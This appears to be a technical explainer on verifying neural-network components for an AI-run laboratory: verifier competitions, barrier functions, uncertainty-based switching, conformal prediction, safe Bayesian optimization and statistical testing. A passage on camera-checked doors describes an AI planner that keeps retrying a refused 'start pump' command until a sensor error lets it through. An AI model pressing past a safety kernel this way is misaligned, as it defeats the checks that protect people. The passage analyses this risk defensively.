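Only one neuron needed a split, because a + b is never negative and its ReLU therefore changes nothing. In a larger network, many neurons may need to be split. Each one doubles the number of combinations, so n such neurons can require 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a billion when n is 30. Practical tools split a few neurons, tighten the bounds, and discard whole groups of cases, but this doesn't always work.

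Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Verification is this hard because a logic puzzle can be turned into a network. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0), and one output reaches 1 only if the inputs solve the puzzle. A second output rules out values between 0 and 1. For a single input x, it can use the formula x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 but not in between. A tool that could always tell quickly whether some input meets both output conditions could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

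### How large a network can the tools handle?

The Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares the leading tools every year on similarly priced cloud computers. The results of the latest round, with 13 tools, appear in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each benchmark is a set of related problems with a total time limit of six hours, so a tool usually has seconds or minutes for each problem. These are some examples:

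| Benchmark | Network | Property | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 neurons, five inputs | The network gives suitable advice for avoiding another aircraft | 116 s |
| safeNLP | 128 hidden neurons | Reworded versions of a sentence keep the same label | 20 s |
| ViT | Image transformers with two or three layers | An image keeps its label if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 100 s |
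| CIFAR-100 | Image classifiers with 17 or 19 convolutional layers | An image keeps its label under small pixel changes | 100 s |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splits and runs on graphics processors. In the main track it proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but parameter count is a poor guide to how hard the proofs are. Some VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change and are much harder.

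Accuracy is also a problem. One benchmark uses image classifiers that researchers trained specifically to make proofs easier. Of those trained for changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, the most accurate labelled about 85% of the test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60% that the label was correct and would stay the same under such changes. A smaller version labelled 84% correctly, with proofs for 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, only 3% of the brightness range, the corresponding classifiers labelled about 57% correctly, with proofs for about 35%. A door detector should do better because these networks have to distinguish ten kinds of object, but it could face the same trade-off between accuracy and provability.

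The verification tools have bugs too. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, yet eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that counted as incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such answers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The true number of false proofs could be higher, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so nobody notices if every tool wrongly proves the same property. Two benchmarks address this by using problems with known answers, including logic puzzles turned into networks and networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

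Vibecheck came second with no incorrect answers. Its makers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the software from a person's instructions. The result is encouraging, but a laboratory should not trust a tool's answer just because the tool did well in a competition. A better safeguard would be for every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal. Bugs in these large tools would then matter much less.

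Rounding causes some of the disagreements. Many tools assume exact real-number arithmetic, but a computer rounds at every step, so a network's output can cross a limit even after a tool has proved that it won't. The organisers now require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly, but they don't penalise a tool if the output misses by no more than 0.0001. A laboratory can't rely on a scoring rule, but it could prove a slightly stricter limit, or use a general-purpose software verifier to analyse the network's program code with the rounding included. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) covers this kind of verifier.

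### A learned controller in the loop

A bound on a single output is not enough for a heater, because the network's command changes the temperature, which is the network's next input. A tool therefore has to start with a range of possible temperatures, calculate the possible commands, use the physics to calculate the next range of temperatures, and repeat. Each step adds a little extra width to the range, which after many steps may be too wide for the tool to prove anything.

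*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 systems of this kind. None of the controllers has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

| System | Hidden layers | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind a braking car | Five, of 20 neurons each | Keep a safe distance for 5 s | All four tools proved it, in under 4 s each |
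| Small four-rotor aircraft | Three, of 64 neurons each | Reach a set height and stay there, over 5 s | One tool needed 33 s, another 58 minutes, and a third could not decide |
| Spacecraft approaching another | Two, of 256 neurons each | Keep below a speed limit that depends on the distance, for 40 s | No tool proved it |

Network size is a poor guide to difficulty for the spacecraft benchmark too. The controller and physics are fairly simple, but the spacecraft's speed limit is a curved function of position, and the benchmark has gone unsolved for another year.

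The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. In a task where a robot drives around an obstacle, one tool took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole regions of states instead of single points.

The tools can also give different results without any of them being wrong. Three of them proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a safe range in time, and the fourth found a violation. The three had modelled a controller that sends a new command every 0.05 seconds, while the fourth had modelled one that reacts continuously. An engineer has to make sure the model uses the same timing as the real controller.

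A network that sets the bench heater's power from two temperatures would be well within these sizes, but one that steers an arm from camera images would exceed them. The longest requirement in the competition also covers only 40 seconds, whereas a reaction may run for hours.

If a shield or a Simplex switch guards the controller, the laboratory doesn't need to verify the controller itself for safety. A proof could still show that, under certain conditions, the controller never triggers the fallback, which would reassure chemists who worry about lost experiments.

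### Learned barrier functions

An invariant has no time limit, and researchers can train a network to provide one. Suppose the controller is fixed and a network calculates a barrier function h from the state of the equipment. Two conditions are enough:

- h is negative in every unsafe state.
- If h is non-negative now, it is still non-negative after the next step.

If h is non-negative at the start, the equipment stays safe by induction. Training makes the conditions hold for the states in the training data, but the induction fails if they are false in even one small region between those states. A verifier therefore has to check them everywhere.

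The *cersyve* benchmark in the neural network competition checks learned barrier functions for nine control tasks. It combines the barrier network, the controller and a model of the equipment into a single network with one output for each condition, so an ordinary verification tool can check the conditions. When a check fails, the full *cersyve* toolkit can use the result to guide further training. A barrier function that passes is as good as one an engineer wrote, because the proof doesn't depend on where the function came from.

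The states in these tasks have between two and six dimensions. The example bench's heater and reaction need only three numbers (the temperatures of the liquid and the element, and the amount of unreacted reagent), which is within that range. But the hand-written function 80 − M − 120a already works for them. A learned function would be more useful for a reaction with several stages, where nobody can find a formula.

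As with any barrier function, the model of the equipment has to be right. In another benchmark, on the stability of a small aircraft, even the physics model is a neural network, trained to approximate the real equations. A proof about that network applies to the aircraft only if somebody also proves a bound on the approximation error.

### Switching when the networks disagree

Friction and contact make it hard to accurately model a vial sliding into a rack, so a team at the University of Liverpool tried to detect when a learned controller is likely to fail. *SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that switches to a hand-written controller when the learned controller's uncertainty gets too high. The system resembles Simplex, except that the switch relies on an estimate of uncertainty.

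The team recorded ten human demonstrations of each task in a simulator, and software turned these into 4,000 varied examples. The researchers trained up to 15 networks, each on a random quarter of the examples. While the robot works, the system goes through these steps 50 times a second:

1. Each network proposes a movement, and the robot follows the average.
2. The system measures how much the proposals differ in each of the movement's seven components.
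3. It compares each difference with a threshold, which is a level that 90%, 95% or 99% of the readings from successful runs stayed below.
4. If more than two components exceed their thresholds in at least eight readings within a short window, the hand-written controller takes over.

The table compares a single network with the combination of networks and threshold that gave the highest success rate. The team counted an accident whenever the robot dropped an object or tilted it by more than 45 degrees. Each figure is an average over 300 simulated runs.

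| Task | Success, one network | Success, with switching | Accidents, one network | Accidents, with switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an object | 75.7% | 99.3% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Move it to another instrument | 67.7% | 98.3% | 11.3% | 1.7% |
| Insert a vial into a rack | 21.3% | 68.0% | 62.3% | 22.7% |

This is a large improvement. For the rack, averaging 15 networks raised the success rate to 42%, and the switch raised it further to 68%. But Jones and colleagues found that the switch didn't reduce accidents there any further than averaging already had. A vial could sit slightly crooked in the rack without the networks disagreeing enough to trigger the switch. Networks that learn from the same ten demonstrations can easily make the same mistake, in which case their agreement can be misread as confidence.

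Switching to the hand-written controller sometimes caused an accident, because it took over at a bad moment and tipped the object. A Simplex switch avoids this by acting while recovery is still certain, but that requires a proven set of recoverable states, which SAFE-CHEM doesn't have. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that no accidents will happen.

They also don't report how well the hand-written controller performs alone. If it were safer than the combined system, a laboratory might prefer to use it all the time and accept slower work. The team also ran the object-moving task on a real arm, but gives no accident rate for those runs. In the simulator, the networks received the object's exact position, so the accident rates don't reflect errors in perception.

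### What would a proof about a camera say?

To verify a door detector, somebody would have to specify which images show a closed door. A small greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 brightness values, and a closed door can look different in the evening, behind a reflection or with a coat in front of it. Nobody can write down the set of pixel arrays that show a closed door, and a laboratory that had such a definition could use it instead of the network.

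Researchers therefore prove something weaker. They take an image with a known label and prove that the network keeps the label for every image within a small distance of it. This rules out some strange failures, but a network that answers "closed" for every image would pass. The proof also covers only images close to the chosen ones.

Those neighbourhoods can be tiny. One benchmark in the competition covers movements of a camera in a room, with shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of about 0.00025 degrees, which is much less than the camera will move if a technician bumps it.

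A more promising approach adds a second network that generates images. In a benchmark about an aircraft on a taxiway, this network takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for changes in the surroundings, and produces the camera's view. The controller then steers from that view. Joining the two networks lets a tool check a property stated in terms of position and heading, which people know how to specify. A laboratory could do the same with a network that generates images of the door at a given angle. But the proof would cover only the images that network can generate, so it would not cover steamed-up glass if the network never generates it.

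Glass is a particular problem in laboratories. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *RoboChemist* that an earlier robot system that relied on depth cameras failed to reconstruct or grasp a transparent test tube.

If the kernel relies on a camera and a neural network to check whether a door is closed, it will sometimes act on a wrong reading. If the network mistakes an open door for a closed one in 1 of every 1,000 images, and the planner sends "start pump" ten times a day while the door is open, the pump will start with the door open about once every 100 days. The proof that the kernel enforces its rule remains valid, but its premise that the readings are accurate is false on those occasions.

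A planner that keeps retrying makes this much worse. If it repeats a refused "start pump" command every second, the kernel examines a new image each time. If the errors vary from image to image, an attempt will succeed after about 17 minutes on average. The kernel should therefore refuse all further attempts until something other than the images shows that the door has moved.

An independent sensor helps more. Suppose the camera wrongly reports a closed door in 1 of 1,000 cases, a door switch does so in 1 of 10,000, and the kernel starts the pump only if both report a closed door. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 of 10 million cases. However, the kernel will also refuse unnecessarily more often, because either sensor can now block the pump.

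The errors may not be independent, though, just as a kernel and a thermal cut-out can fail together if they share a thermometer. If the door's glass panel has fallen out, the switch on the frame still reports "closed", and the camera may not detect the missing glass. A gas sensor would fail for different reasons, so it would add more protection than a second camera.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can limit a detector's error rate without any knowledge of how the network works. Suppose the door network gives each image a higher score the more the door looks closed. The laboratory collects 999 images of open doors that it didn't use for training, and records the highest score among them. The kernel accepts "closed" only if a new image scores higher than that maximum.

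The guarantee holds because a new image of an open door, if it comes from the same conditions as the 999 others, is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The probability that it has the highest score, and so causes the kernel to misjudge the door, is at most 1 in 1,000. In general, for n examples and an acceptable error rate α, the threshold is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up.

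The assumption that new cases resemble the old ones is called exchangeability. It fails if the laboratory installs a new lamp, or if all 999 images come from one afternoon. The error rate is also an average, so the detector could be wrong half the time at night and still meet the limit, if it is almost perfect in daylight and few of the images were taken at night.

Robots pose a further problem because their behaviour changes over time. Jones and colleagues point out that FAIL-Detect, which uses conformal prediction to recognise when a robot is about to fail, is sensitive to changes in the robot's speed.

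The assumption is even harder to defend for predictions about experiments. A laboratory could use past reactions to calibrate a forecast of peak temperature, but an AI planner searches for reactions unlike them.

### Can an optimizer explore safely?

Many AI-run laboratories choose their experiments with Bayesian optimization. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, predicts the result of each possible experiment and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The optimizer then chooses an experiment that looks promising or would provide a lot of information.

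If the limits are known in advance, the optimizer does not need to be verified, because it chooses numbers and the kernel can reject any that are out of range. The difficult case is a limit that depends on an unknown response, such as the highest dosing rate that keeps a vessel below 80 °C.

Safe Bayesian optimization starts from an experiment known to be safe and expands outwards. As a simplified example, suppose chemists are sure that the peak temperature rises by at most 5 °C for each extra millilitre per minute, and that the thermometer is accurate to 1 °C.

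| Run | Dosing rate | Measured peak | Highest rate now known to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 ml/min | 60 °C | 2 + (80 − 61)/5 = 5.8 ml/min |
| 2 | 5 ml/min | 68 °C | 5 + (80 − 69)/5 = 7.2 ml/min |

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, does this with the uncertainty of a Gaussian process. For a temperature limit, the central condition is:

μ(x) + βσ(x) ≤ 80

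Here μ(x) is the predicted peak for experiment x, σ(x) is the model's uncertainty, and β sets how cautious the algorithm is. With a suitable β, there is a high probability, chosen by the user, that every experiment in the series is safe.

This guarantee requires a safe starting point, limited measurement noise, and a response that is as smooth as the user assumes. In chemistry, the smoothness assumption is the weakest of the three. Above a certain dosing rate, a reaction may give off heat faster than the cooling jacket removes it, and the peak temperature can jump by tens of degrees after a tiny increase in the rate. Measurements taken below that rate don't reveal the jump. If 7.1 ml/min is past the jump in the example, the next run could overheat even though every calculation was correct.

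The method can also be too cautious, because the optimizer will never reach a better set of conditions that lies beyond an unsafe region. A laboratory could use safe Bayesian optimization to reduce the number of commands the kernel has to refuse, while keeping the kernel's limit on unreacted reagent, which doesn't depend on how smoothly the temperature changes.

### What can anyone prove about a language model?

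Most of what can be proved about a language-model planner concerns the software around the model. For example, a program can restrict each word the model produces to those a grammar allows, so every finished output is a valid command. The proof is about the program and the grammar, so it holds for any model, but the model can still write a valid recipe that adds sodium to water.

A laboratory can also establish what the model does with one fixed input by running it with randomness turned off and recording the output. But with 100,000 possible tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different inputs of 1,000 tokens, and changing a single token, such as "not", can reverse the meaning. A small change in a pixel does not have this effect, so the usual method of verifying a region of similar inputs works better for images than for text.

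The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to a proof about language in the competition. One of its two small networks recognises medical questions, and the other recognises when somebody asks whether they are talking to a robot. The researchers reworded each relevant sentence in many ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. A tool then tries to prove that the network gives the right label everywhere in the box.

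A laboratory could use such a classifier to flag requests about toxic gases. But a new wording may fall outside the box, and the language model that produces the 30 numbers remains unverified. The classifier also identifies only the topic of a sentence, not whether a procedure is safe.

Size is another barrier. The transformers in the image benchmark have the same basic design as a language model, but researchers cut them down to two or three layers, with three attention heads each, so that the tools might be able to verify them. Large language models have dozens of layers and often hundreds of billions of parameters.

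Faster tools would not solve the deeper problem that nobody has a formula for "dangerous experiment". *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists both scale and the limited range of properties that people can express as current challenges for neural networks in general. A complete formula for a planner would have to cover all of chemistry, and a laboratory that had one would do better to put it in the kernel.

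Tests such as LabSafety Bench measure how often a model recognises hazards, but no score on them is a proof. The same is true of tests on robots. In Zhang and colleagues' RoboChemist system, a vision-language model divides an experiment into steps, marks where the robot should grip, and then uses camera images to assess whether each step succeeded. In one experiment, the robot keeps adding acid to a pink solution until the model classifies the solution as colourless. These checks raised the success rate on all seven basic tasks, for example from 70% to 90% for heating a platinum wire.

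If the model fails to detect the colour change, the robot will keep pouring acid. A kernel can't detect the change either, but it can enforce a maximum volume, and this enforcement is easy to prove.

### How much testing would replace a proof?

If nobody can prove that a component is safe, a laboratory can run it many times and count the failures. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, a laboratory can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about:

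3/n

RoboChemist successfully stirred a solution in all 20 trials. By this rule, its true failure rate could still be as high as 15%, or 14% by the exact formula.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. Suppose a learned component must have no more than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the limit IEC 61508 sets for a continuous safety function at SIL 3. To support that claim with 95% confidence, the laboratory would need about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. One bench running day and night would take more than 3,400 years, and a thousand benches would take almost three and a half years. A single dangerous failure would make the test even longer.

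The calculation also assumes that the component and its working conditions stay the same. A new version of a language model is a different component, so the count starts again, and providers release new versions far more often than every three years. Running the same routine procedure on a thousand benches also provides only weak evidence about an unusual procedure.

Requiring less of the learned component is more realistic. Showing that it makes no more than one dangerous error in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of testing without such an error, or four months on one bench. If an independent safeguard misses at most one in 10,000 of those errors, the two together meet the limit of one in 10 million hours. For a camera that watches a door, the safeguard could be a switch and a relay, whose failure rates engineers can estimate from years of data on similar parts.
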